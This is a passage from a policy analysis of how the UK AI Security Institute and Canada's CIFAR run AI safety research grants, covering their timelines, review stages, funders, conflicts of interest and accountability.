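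The longest known delay came before anyone could apply. The planned start was 259 days after the announcement. Neither measure includes the first 188 of those days, almost three quarters, because they came before the closing date.

Politics probably explains some of the wait. The prime minister called a general election on the day of the announcement, and his party lost it in July. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes the October launch as the new Labour government adding detail to a scheme its predecessor had announced. AISI also had to agree on a process with UKRI, and it is unclear how long that took. A faster review would not have shortened this part of the delay.

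The delivery partners also changed during these months. In May the government had named the Alan Turing Institute as a partner alongside UKRI, but by October the only partners were EPSRC and Innovate UK. The Turing later won one of the 20 grants. Its withdrawal, whatever the reason, avoided a conflict of interest, because it would otherwise have been applying to a competition it was helping to run.

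### From 300 applications to 20

AISI received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits. The outside reviewers cut them to 82, or at most 27%. An expert panel then compared those 82, and AISI chose 20 of them, or 24%. At most 6.7% of applicants received a grant. Each grant could be up to £200,000, so 20 grants could use up the whole £4 million the government had set aside for the first phase.

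The sift was the quickest stage and removed the most proposals. At three hours per reviewer, the reading came to 450 hours, or about 90 minutes for each of the 300 applications. If three people read each one, every reviewer had about six to read and half an hour for each. That is probably enough time to recognise a weak proposal, but it is much less clear that it is enough to tell the 80th best from the 100th, especially in a new field where reviewers may disagree about what counts as good work. UKRI and AISI reserved the right to use partial randomisation when shortlisting, but AISI's later description of the selection did not mention it.

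Siân John, a member of EPSRC and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel, which judged the shortlist on merit and potential impact. The panel had little time, because shortlisted applicants had until 9 January to send their full budgets and AISI wanted to decide by the middle of the month. Discussing each of the 82 proposals for ten minutes would take almost 14 hours. A shortlist of 40 would have taken about half as long and still given AISI two candidates for every grant, but the sift would have required finer distinctions based on the same half-hour reading.

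AISI made the final selection based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims. It has not published the panel's ranking or said whether it followed that ranking, which makes it hard to judge how useful it was to separate the review from the final decision. If AISI simply took the panel's top 20, its decision was close to a formality and it could have let the panel decide. If it replaced many of them, its own staff must have read the proposals closely, and the arrangement saved them less work than it appears.

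AISI made the final decision on every project, and it evidently interpreted its theme broadly. One grant went to a team led by Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, who works on "hard choices", where neither option is better and yet they are not equal. Her team wants AI systems to recognise such cases and ask a person to decide. In the University of Oxford's *The Parity Model*, she argues that regulation alone is too slow and that "We need to change AI at the design level." This work is arguably closer to making models safer than to protecting the systems around them, a distinction AISI drew in its guidance.

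### How the partners saved time

UKRI recruited its reviewers while applicants were still writing. Its invitation to reviewers opened on the same day as the call and closed one day before the deadline for proposals, so the sift could begin two days after the deadline. A funder that waits for applications before recruiting reviewers can better match reviewers to the subjects, but it may lose several weeks.

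Applicants also needed only an approximate budget at first. Those on the shortlist then supplied a detailed one, along with information about their partners. At a university, a full budget usually requires the research office to calculate salaries, overheads and other costs. If that takes two days of work, the two-stage approach saved the more than 218 applicants who failed at the sift over 430 days. The 82 who went through, however, had to prepare their full budgets between mid-December and 9 January, when many British universities close for at least a week.

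The shortlisted applicants sent their due diligence information at the same time, so UKRI could start its checks before AISI chose the winners, much as in the faster version of the hypothetical cycle described earlier. This would mean collecting details on 82 projects to fund 20. AISI has not disclosed how many checks UKRI finished before the decision.

The UK lead organisation had to carry out the checks on foreign partners. UKRI did not ask for evidence of these checks at the application stage, but could review them later in its routine audits. This is faster for the funder, mostly because the lead organisation does the work, and it relies on universities being careful.

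Another rule kept down the number of applications by letting each person lead only one and co-lead only one other. Universities could submit any number, so they did not need to hold internal competitions. Even so, if each of the 300 applications took one person a week to write, applicants spent about six years of work on the competition, most of it on unsuccessful applications.

### Who answers for the money

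The handover from AISI to UKRI was less risky than most because AISI's parent department also sponsors UKRI. The department's accounting officer therefore answers for both AISI's spending and UKRI's standards. UKRI also has its own accounting officer, its chief executive. Neither the call nor the award notice identifies the senior official responsible for the scheme.

Suppose a university spent part of its grant on an unrelated project. The project officer should be the first to notice, from the quarterly figures, and could withhold the next payment. If nobody noticed, Parliament could ask the department's accounting officer why AISI had chosen the original project and why UKRI had missed the problem. The department would have to answer even though UKRI had sent the money. But it could rely on UKRI's audit rights and experience, whereas a ministry using a newly formed charity might have nothing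 comparable.

The conditions are less clear about who makes everyday decisions. A single project officer is the main contact for both UKRI and AISI, which is convenient for grant holders. But changes to the budget require "our" written approval, and the conditions don't specify whether AISI or UKRI has the final say. If a team wanted to move money from salaries to computing, AISI would be the better judge of whether the research needed it, but UKRI would hold the contract.

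Even the winners described the source of their money differently. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) credits AISI for its two grants, together worth up to £400,000. Oxford's law faculty thanks UKRI for Chang's grant. Oxford's engineering department, in *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, mistook the award notice for a new national strategy. These differences don't affect the research, but someone with a complaint about a project could reasonably be unsure where to send it.

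### What the projects have produced

Several projects have published work or described it in public. The geolocation project probably has the most to show. Its team studied vision-language models, AI systems that process both images and text and are becoming good at working out where a photograph was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the models do this and what it means for privacy. The project's three leaders are among its authors. Privacy International then published a policy report, *Nowhere to Hide*, which acknowledges AISI's funding and warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (maliciously publishing someone's private details).

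A team at Imperial College London is working on how to run AI models so that the computer's operator cannot read the user's data. One way is to split the software into sealed compartments, and the c3infer project's website, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, lists papers on how these compartments can exchange data safely. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes AISI-supported research on AI in major-hazard sites in an account of its work on AI regulation. The programme's grant to the HSE very likely funded this research, which is a good example of work that reached a regulator directly because the regulator carried it out.

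The Turing's grant was for research on AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents. The institute published a report on the same subject in February 2026, probably as a result of the grant. The report recommends that ministers prepare a response strategy specifically for AI-driven disinformation after events such as terror attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

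Other teams have described work in progress. At King's, Caitlin Bentley is designing simulated exercises so that people who supervise autonomous ships keep the skills to take over in an emergency. Yali Du is testing whether commonly available AI models cooperate with or exploit one another. Chang's team is building a prototype app for personal decisions. Oxford calls the project modest and its models "toy" versions, which is about what one would expect from a year and £200,000.

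AISI's grants page contains no evaluation of the programme, and no independent one appears to be public. Nearly all the public information about the scheme comes from AISI, the government or the grant holders, who have little reason to criticise it. It is hard to judge whether the selection was good without knowing what the rejected proposals offered or what the teams would have done without a grant. A useful evaluation could compare the 20 winners with some of the 62 applicants who reached the panel and were rejected. Many of them probably did related work with other money, or could explain why they did not.

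### The missing second phase

The first phase was meant to lead to larger grants. The government had announced £8.5 million in total, with the remaining £4.5 million to follow "in due course". *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, also told researchers to expect "more substantial awards" in later rounds. AISI planned to use the results of the first projects to decide what to fund next, and one of its main criteria for success was whether the first phase identified promising directions for the larger grants.

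AISI's grants page lists the programme as closed and does not mention a second phase or what happened to the £4.5 million. AISI may have moved the money to other grants, or the department may have withdrawn it or let it lapse. AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, one month after the first projects were due to start, so their results cannot have been the reason for the new fund.

This also harms the researchers. A 12-month exploratory grant makes most sense if a bigger one might follow, and some teams presumably applied with that in mind. As described earlier, Van der Meulen argued that funders and researchers cooperate better when they expect to need each other again. AISI spent a year building relationships with 20 teams, many of them new to AI safety, and then left them without the follow-on competition it had advertised.

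## The UK's Alignment Project: an institute runs a fund with outside money

AISI ran its next two grant schemes itself. For the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, its staff took over the work that UKRI had done for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. For the Alignment Project, which followed in July, AISI also brought in companies, charities and other governments as funders, so it had to settle how much say each would have.

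### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund is a £5 million programme, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It gives grants of up to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in any country. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. A researcher, whom AISI calls a "Research Sponsor", then helps each shortlisted applicant with the full proposal.

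Funding was slow under the original terms. AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) gave the institute 12 weeks to shortlist an application and another 12 to decide on the full proposal, not counting the time applicants needed to write it. The institute normally paid only after the project had ended and it had approved the final report, so a small non-profit would have had to cover its researchers' salaries until then.

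AISI received more than a hundred applications in the first three months, along with requests for a clearer and faster programme. It announced monthly payments and better guidance on costs in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It also cut its own share of the timetable from 24 weeks to no more than eight. The two stages and the sponsors stayed the same, so AISI had probably allowed much of the original 24 weeks for proposals waiting in a queue. It has not published how long its decisions actually take.

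### Who wrote the research agenda

AI alignment means making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the Alignment Project. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and the other is to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI divided these goals into questions for different disciplines, including information theory, game theory and cognitive science.

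The agenda covers some topics in more detail because AISI's own teams or their collaborators have worked on them, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers. Many of the questions therefore concern scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), and in particular debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. AISI warned applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance and invited proposals on other topics.

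This agenda is much more specific than the one AISI had for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, when it was still discovering the field. Researchers who work on a problem can ask better questions about it, but they may also prefer answers that resemble their own work.

AISI appointed seven outside advisers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. AISI says their job is to guide the project's "direction and research focus", and Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder that backs the project, describes their role similarly. Neither description includes choosing projects. It is unclear how much the advisers shaped the first agenda, which was ready when AISI announced them.

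### From a short form to a decision

The first-stage application was short, with up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the expected results and 200 for the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), proposals had to pass all five. ARIA, by contrast, lets great strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another.

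AISI carried out initial due diligence before anyone judged the quality of the proposals, which is even earlier than in the faster version of the hypothetical cycle. This is practical if the first check is mostly a database search, and AISI could leave the slower questions for the shortlist.

The Research Sponsors then reviewed the forms. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, or at most 12.6%. Each shortlisted applicant had about four weeks to work with a sponsor on the method, the risks and the budget.

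AISI kept the sponsors out of the final assessment to avoid "advocacy bias" towards proposals they had helped to write. A separate panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel made the final selection. In its later account, AISI refers to expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which may be the same two bodies. AISI does not name the members of any of these bodies in its guidance or its award notice.

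AISI funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted applications (59%), compared with 24% in the Systemic AI Safety Grants. A short list makes sense when every applicant on it gets weeks of a researcher's help, but it also means that most of the selection happened at the first stage. AISI's own researchers rejected at least 87% of the applications after reading about 1,200 words of each, and the independent panel never saw them. If AISI's staff do favour work like their own, that preference would matter most at this stage. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so they had little chance of noticing if their application had been misread. NSF sends every applicant the full reviews.

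Because AISI ran the scheme itself, it could drop some of UKRI's restrictions. Researchers abroad could lead projects, and people without an employer could apply, and AISI might match them with an organisation to hold the grant. In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, AISI promises to cover all eligible costs.

A successful applicant's organisation signs an agreement with the funder or funders paying for the project. When AISI funds the grant, the agreement is presumably with its parent department. AISI's *How to apply* (2025) says these agreements are standard and non-negotiable, but that other funders may set different terms. Payments go to the host organisation monthly in arrears, after it has reported on its milestones.

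### The calendar

| Event | Date | Days after the first deadline | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project announced and call opened | 30 July 2025 | –42 | Record |
| Expressions of interest due | 10 September 2025 | 0 | Published deadline |
| Applicants heard the result of the first stage | 17 September 2025 | 7 | Plan |
| Full applications due | 15 October 2025 | 35 | Published deadline |
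| AISI told applicants its decision | 5 to 19 November 2025 | 56 to 70 | Plan |
| Projects started | 26 November to 17 December 2025 | 77 to 98 | Calculated from the plan |
| Government announced 60 awards | 20 February 2026 | 163 | Record |

The planned start dates are based on recipients taking one or two weeks to sign the agreement and starting within two weeks of signing. AISI was willing to accept later starts, for example if a team needed to recruit, though it had made them difficult in the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

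The announcement came 93 days after the last planned date for decisions, but the decisions may have been made earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* shows that ministers announced the awards on the closing day of an international AI summit in India, and they may have saved the news for the occasion. Time to decision was therefore probably between 56 and 163 days.

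New money may also have affected the timing. The day before the awards, OpenAI announced its contribution and said it would pay for more projects that had already passed review. So the review had finished by then, but AISI may not have been able to confirm all 60 projects until the money was certain. If it told the strongest applicants in November and the others in February, the search for more funders did not delay the first group. If everyone had to wait, the search may have delayed research that was ready to begin.

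Whether the Alignment Project was faster than the Systemic AI Safety Grants depends on where the count starts. The earlier scheme took between 80 and 150 days from its deadline to naming winners, compared with 163 for the Alignment Project, even though the earlier scheme involved two organisations. But Alignment Project applicants had submitted only a short form by the first deadline, so the 163 days include five weeks in which they waited for the shortlist and wrote full proposals. Counting from the first public announcement of each scheme, the Alignment Project took 205 days to name its winners and the earlier scheme took between 268 and 338. Most of the improvement came from opening the call on the day of the announcement instead of months later. The 205 days do not include the time AISI must have spent assembling the backers before July 2025.

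### Whose money it is, and who can choose

The fund had more than £15 million at its launch, and new backers added £12 million by February 2026. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total.

| Backer | Known contribution | Choice of projects |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Amount not published | Runs the selection |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Up to $1 million | Canadian research only |
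| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits | May score applications |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, amount not published | May score applications |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | Says it does not influence selection |
| Microsoft | Amount not published | May score applications |
| Venture investors | Investment in exchange for shares | Presumably choose their own companies |

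The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the figure for Amazon, CIFAR (2025) gives the one for Canada, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions Anthropic's computing resources. The other backers include UKRI, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several smaller charitable funds, and AISI has not published what each gave. It is also unclear whether Amazon's credits count towards the £27 million. If they do, the cash could be as little as £22 million.

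Under AISI's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders can also sign their own agreements with researchers, so the Alignment Project seems to work more like a shared application system than a single pot of money. AISI finds and reviews the proposals, and funders can pick from them without hiring their own reviewers. Researchers can reach more than a dozen possible funders with one form. AISI's announcement does not match projects to funders, so outsiders can't tell how much the funders used their right to apply their own criteria.

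The outside money also lets AISI support work that public money is poorly suited to fund. AISI recommended that Alignment Project work generally last six to 24 months, but only four to six months if AISI funded it directly. It does not explain the difference, although a project that starts in late November has only about four months before the government's financial year ends. British subsidy rules also limit a commercial enterprise to £315,000 of this kind of public grant over three years. Venture investors can invest more, and *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post aimed at founders, mentions investments from $100,000 to $2 million.

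OpenAI's contribution is less direct. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that runs research funds for donors, is "supporting the grant's administration", while Business Today reports that the non-profit is administering the grant. AISI also lists Renaissance Philanthropy as a backer, but neither OpenAI nor AISI has explained whether it holds the money, signs agreements with researchers or only passes funds to the British government.

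The answer affects who is accountable. If the money enters the department's accounts, the accounting officer answers to Parliament for it as for any other spending. If Renaissance Philanthropy pays the researchers itself, AISI chooses the projects but a private body in another country is responsible for the payments. AISI would then have brought the work in-house from UKRI and handed part of it to another implementing organisation. That could be reasonable, since a non-profit can hold a donor's money across financial years and pay foreign recipients on terms that suit them.

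### What happened to the second round

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to open applications for a second round that summer, but the round did not open. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason. It now describes the whole £27 million as awarded in the first round, so the most likely explanation is that a second round needed new money that AISI did not have. The extra contributions in February may have added to the shortage, because they funded more first-round projects instead of a later call. That was probably the right use of the money if the additional projects were good, since the researchers had already applied.

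The change was hardest on the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded. They had spent weeks developing proposals with AISI's researchers, and AISI had told them they could revise and resubmit in future rounds. AISI had already failed to hold the second phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, so researchers have good reason not to plan around its announcements of future funding.

### AI companies paying for research on their own products

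OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI systems or the computing power to run them. A good alignment project might show that one of their safety methods doesn't work, or that a product is more dangerous than its maker claims. A company that helps fund the research has a reason to prefer projects that won't do this.

The government has other ties to these companies. In July 2025, the month it launched the Alignment Project, it signed an agreement with OpenAI covering alignment research and the use of AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AISI also advertises its priority access to leading models when it recruits staff. It would have reasons to stay on good terms with the developers even if they gave no money to the fund.

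OpenAI says that its grant does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only lets the fund afford more of the approved projects. The dates largely support this for the first round. AISI had published its agenda and closed the call more than five months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so OpenAI could hardly have shaped the research questions and probably had no effect on the shortlist. It could still have influenced which approved projects received funding, but there is no public evidence that it did.

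OpenAI's assurance would be weaker in a later round, because AISI would write the agenda knowing that OpenAI had provided a fifth of the previous fund. Its staff might avoid a question that would embarrass OpenAI, even if nobody asked them to. The assurance also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon backed the project from the start, under rules that let every funder score applications. NSF handled this better in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, where donors had no part in the decisions.

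Publication may be a bigger problem than selection. AISI told applicants that it would decide any publishing restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and that they should check the funder's requirements before sharing results. Some flexibility is reasonable for a start-up with trade secrets or for research that could help an attacker. But a company that can delay publication could hold back unwelcome results even if it has no influence over which projects win. AISI could address most of this risk by stating that no funder may block or delay publication for commercial reasons, and by listing who paid for each project.

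Two of the advisers have ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants, for an AI system designed to be safe and easy to inspect. Schmidt Sciences has separately funded both Kolter and Bengio. LawZero's grant is not evidence of favouritism, because the advisers have no published role in selection. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but it has not said how it did so in this case. A statement that Bengio had no part in the decision would have helped.

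Some critics have the opposite worry, that the companies are giving too little. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the £27 million a rounding error compared with spending on AI development and questioned how seriously the backers took the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion, and its grant is less than a thousandth of one percent of that. But the sums are large for the researchers. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment projects in 2024. OpenAI's $7.5 million is more than half of that. If OpenAI stopped giving, many researchers would feel a loss that the company would barely notice, so AISI has good reason to find other sources before it relies on this one.

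### The technical staff AISI needs

AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to its page on the project, but only some of them work on alignment. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their time the first round took.

The sift was the most concentrated work. If two people each spent half an hour on every one of the 800 forms, it took 800 hours. AISI had planned to finish within a week of the deadline, which would take about 22 people working full-time. Staff could start on early applications while the call was still open, but researchers tend to submit at the last minute.

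Mentoring took longer but was easier to spread out. If each of the 101 shortlisted applicants received three hours of a sponsor's time a week for four weeks, the total would be about 1,200 hours, or the full-time work of eight people during those weeks. If each sponsor took five proposals, AISI would need about 20 sponsors, each working 15 hours a week on them.

Monitoring needs fewer hours. AISI expected sponsors to hold monthly calls with most projects. If a call, the preparation for it and the milestone report take five hours, 60 projects need 300 hours a month, or about two full-time staff. But two people could not cover all the subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and rules could govern AI systems, while Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Someone who can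 judge the Stanford experiment may be unable to judge the economic model. AISI therefore needs a few hours a month from many specialists, who have to keep that time free alongside their own research.

AISI also needs people who were not involved earlier to review running projects. It kept sponsors off the final panel, but they work with the team once the project begins. A sponsor who shortlisted a proposal, helped to write it and then talks to the team every month knows the project better than anyone else at AISI, but may be the last to admit that it is failing. AISI could ask a second researcher to review the larger projects halfway through, which would add only a few days of work.

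On these assumptions, the sift and the mentoring together took about 2,000 hours, a little over one researcher's working year, to distribute £27 million. That excludes the final panel and the administrative work, for which AISI was hiring a strategy and operations associate at the launch, according to the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*. The total is small for a fund of this size, but it is hard to supply because AISI needs most of the hours within about five weeks, from people who understand alignment well enough to judge it.

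## Canada: the government pays and CIFAR awards

AISI's researchers may have spent about 2,000 hours choosing the Alignment Project's grants. The Canadian government leaves that work to a charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In November 2024 the government gave CIFAR 27 million Canadian dollars (about £15 million) to run a research programme for the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR writes the calls for proposals, organises the review and awards the grants.

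CIFAR funds research in many fields, with money from governments, foundations, companies and individual donors. It has been the government's partner in the national AI strategy since 2017. The federal record gives the new programme's purpose as providing contributions to CIFAR and names no other recipient, so the government seems to have designed the programme around CIFAR.

### Two streams of research

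According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute has an initial budget of $50 million over five years and is part of the federal ministry for industry and science. It supports research through two streams. In the investigator-led stream, researchers propose projects and CIFAR chooses among them. In the government-directed stream, the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, works on government priorities, such as cybersecurity, and on projects with safety institutes in other countries.

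The second stream lets ministers have urgent questions studied without going through CIFAR. For example, they could ask the National Research Council to test whether a chatbot could help intruders break into a power company's network, instead of waiting for a professor to propose the study. That should also give them less reason to interfere with CIFAR's choices. CIFAR's share is 54% of the $50 million, and the launch announcement does not give the split of the rest between the National Research Council and the ministry's own office.

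### What the government fixes and what CIFAR decides

A contribution agreement is a contract under which a Canadian federal department gives an outside organisation money for a stated purpose. It is stricter than an ordinary federal grant because the recipient must meet performance conditions, account for its spending and accept audits. The ministry can therefore audit CIFAR's spending even if it does not help choose the projects.

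The ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, publishes a short record of this agreement, which runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The agreement funds research on "critical questions related to AI safety". The expected results include new knowledge, trained specialists, material that policy-makers can use, and collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies. The record does not specify the research topics, the number of grants or the timetable for awarding them, though the full agreement may.

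| Task | Fixed by the government | Left to CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | AI safety, and the institute's broad priorities | The topics of each call |
| Budget | $27 million until March 2029 | The number and size of the grants |
| Review | No published rule | Its Research Council, with outside experts in at least one call |
| Final selection | No published rule | Its Research Council or its management |
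| Reporting | The expected results, and CIFAR's duty to account for the money | What the researchers report, and when |

Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis direct the programme and chair the Research Council, which has 11 members including them. Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, studies the privacy and security of machine learning. Régis, a professor and legal scholar at the Université de Montréal, works on AI regulation.

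CIFAR has described the council's powers in two ways. Brooks (2024), in the CIFAR article *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, wrote that the council would meet monthly "to set priorities and make funding decisions". (CAISI here means the Canadian institute, not the US body with the same initials.) But when CIFAR advertised for members, it described their job as "advice and guidance", so it is unclear whether the council makes the final selection or CIFAR's management can overrule it. This probably has little effect on speed, but an auditor would want to know who approved each grant.

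CIFAR requires little reporting from researchers. Under its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, a 2025 call for the social sciences and humanities, they write one report after the first year and another within 45 days of finishing. They also present their findings briefly to the council and attend an annual meeting. By contrast, AISI asked for quarterly reports in the Systemic AI Safety Grants. An annual report seems proportionate for $70,000 a year, although CIFAR could be slow to notice a stalled project.

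### From the launch to the first ten grants

| Event | Date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement began | 8 November 2024 | –4 |
| Government launched the institute | 12 November 2024 | 0 |
| CIFAR named the two directors | 12 December 2024 | 30 |
| Applications for three council seats closed | 16 December 2024 | 34 |
| CIFAR named the full council | 3 February 2025 | 83 |
| First call was open | By 12 February 2025 | 92 at most |
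| First call closed | 27 February 2025 | 107 |
| CIFAR announced ten grants | 4 June 2025 | 204 |

The call's opening date is not public. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* on 12 February that the call was open, so setting up the programme took no more than 92 days and applicants had at least 15 days to apply. The council was due to hold its first meeting in January to set priorities. If CIFAR waited for that meeting before opening the call, applicants had at most eight weeks. The review and announcement took 97 days.

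CIFAR started quickly compared with AISI, which needed 146 days to get from announcing the Systemic AI Safety Grants to opening the call, even with UKRI's reviewers and contracts available. CIFAR had to find two directors and a council in less time. It helped that the agreement was already in force on launch day, and that CIFAR advertised the council seats the same day, before it had named the directors. CIFAR also had an application portal and experience of running research networks in health and agriculture.

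Counting from the launch makes the process look faster than it was, however. The government had announced the $50 million in April 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The first grants came about 14 months later, and half of that time passed before the launch.

The council may have made its decisions well before 4 June, so the time to decision was at most 97 days. The announcement quotes Evan Solomon, who became the responsible minister after the federal election on 28 April, and CIFAR may have waited for him to take office before publishing the results. There is no published date for the first payment.

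### The later calls

| Call | Closed | Results announced | Days between | Awards (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst grants | 27 February 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 97 | 10 of $100,000 |
| Solution Networks | 15 April 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 218 | 2 of $700,000 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 14 November 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 134 | 8 of up to $140,000 |

Catalyst grants pay for small, original projects. The first ten each lasted a year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. In one, Alán Aspuru-Guzik at Toronto is designing safety systems for AI-run chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

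A Solution Network is a team of up to six people from different fields who build something for practical use. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first two. One is making a free tool to help courts detect AI-generated evidence. The other is working on language models that misclassify Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak, as offensive. According to CIFAR, the call asked for expressions of interest, so the 218 days probably include the time teams needed to write full proposals.

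For the social sciences call, CIFAR planned to decide in January 2026, between 48 and 78 days after the deadline, and to start the projects before the federal financial year ended on 31 March. It announced the results three days before that date. The criteria gave 35% of the score to likely benefit to society and only 15% to the applicants' research excellence, which should help newcomers to AI safety. CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects and funded eight. One will test whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' political attitudes more than a single conversation does (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Another will develop a way for Indigenous communities to govern the AI they use.

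### The money awarded and the money available

CIFAR awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in the first year, according to Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. That equals ten grants of $100,000 plus two of $700,000. Probably a little less than that came from the $27 million, because the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in poorer countries, paid for part of one network.

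CIFAR made twelve more awards in early 2026. Four were Canada's part of the Alignment Project, at $165,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The other eight came from the social sciences call. If all of this money came from the same agreement, CIFAR had awarded a little over $4 million by the end of March 2026, or about 15% of the agreement's total, after almost a third of its term.

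CIFAR may have used some of the other 85%. It has to pay for staff, meetings and the council's honoraria, probably from the same agreement. Davidson's highlights of the first year also include a safety studio at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, and a study of 11 AI models by the Vector Institute in Toronto. Neither is among the 12 projects, so CIFAR may be supporting the institutes in other ways. The government has not published how much it expected CIFAR to spend each year, and new programmes often start small.

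CIFAR will have to award money much faster to spend most of it on research. It had been awarding about $3 million a year, and spending the remaining $23 million by March 2029 would take more than $7.5 million a year. Even if running costs used up 15% of the full $27 million, CIFAR would need to double its rate. It also has less time than the 2029 deadline suggests, because a two-year project must start by the end of March 2027 to finish within the agreement.

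Small grants make it harder to spend $27 million, since it would take 270 of them at $100,000 each. Larger awards are apparently coming. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* lists a second call, which closed on 21 April 2026, for up to three Solution Networks. At $700,000 each, three networks would bring the total to about 23% of the money. If CIFAR takes as long as it did with the first networks, it will announce the new ones in late November.

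A lack of good proposals could also explain the slow start, but CIFAR does not appear to have published application numbers for any of its calls. The only hint is that it funded more social science projects than it had planned, which suggests that good proposals were not lacking.

### Did distance from government protect the topics?

The government has several ways to influence the agenda of CIFAR's programme, which CIFAR calls independent. An office in the ministry oversees the institute's research agenda, and CIFAR (2024) promised at the launch that its stream "will support priorities identified by CAISI". The Research Council includes Joel Martin, a senior scientist and executive at the National Research Council. The minister also announced the contribution to the Alignment Project.

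Papernot and Régis still seem to have made real choices. At a CIFAR webinar that Lowey reported on, they said the programme would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the longer-term possibility that far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also excluded the environmental effects of AI, to keep the money for safety. They used the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, as their guide. Relying on an outside report gives their choices some protection, because a minister who disliked a topic would have to dispute an international scientific review as well as two professors.

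However, a focus on near-term risks also suited the government, which had named disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference at the launch. The later calls also stayed close to the institute's priorities. The social sciences call listed them, and one of the two streams in the 2026 network call is entirely about AI-generated content. The directors may simply agree with the ministry. There is no public case of CIFAR funding a topic that the ministry opposed, which would make the directors' independence clearer.

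CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) reported that the first grants came as governments were turning from AI safety towards encouraging people to use AI. CIFAR nevertheless funded safety research on automated attacks against language models, on using debate to align AI with human values, and on a guardrail for AI agents. By January 2026, it listed the loss of human control among the risks its programme addressed.

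The length of the agreement has probably protected the programme more than CIFAR's independence has. The programme continued on the same terms even though, between its launch and first grants, the government's main AI bill died in Parliament, the country held an election and a new minister took over. AISI, which is inside a ministry, twice announced a further round of grants but did not hold it. The protection is limited because Parliament normally has to approve the money for federal contributions each year.

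### When the judges and the applicants know one another

When he was appointed, Papernot praised Canada's AI community as "tightly-knit" because this helps people from different fields work together. It also means the people awarding the money work with many of the researchers seeking it.

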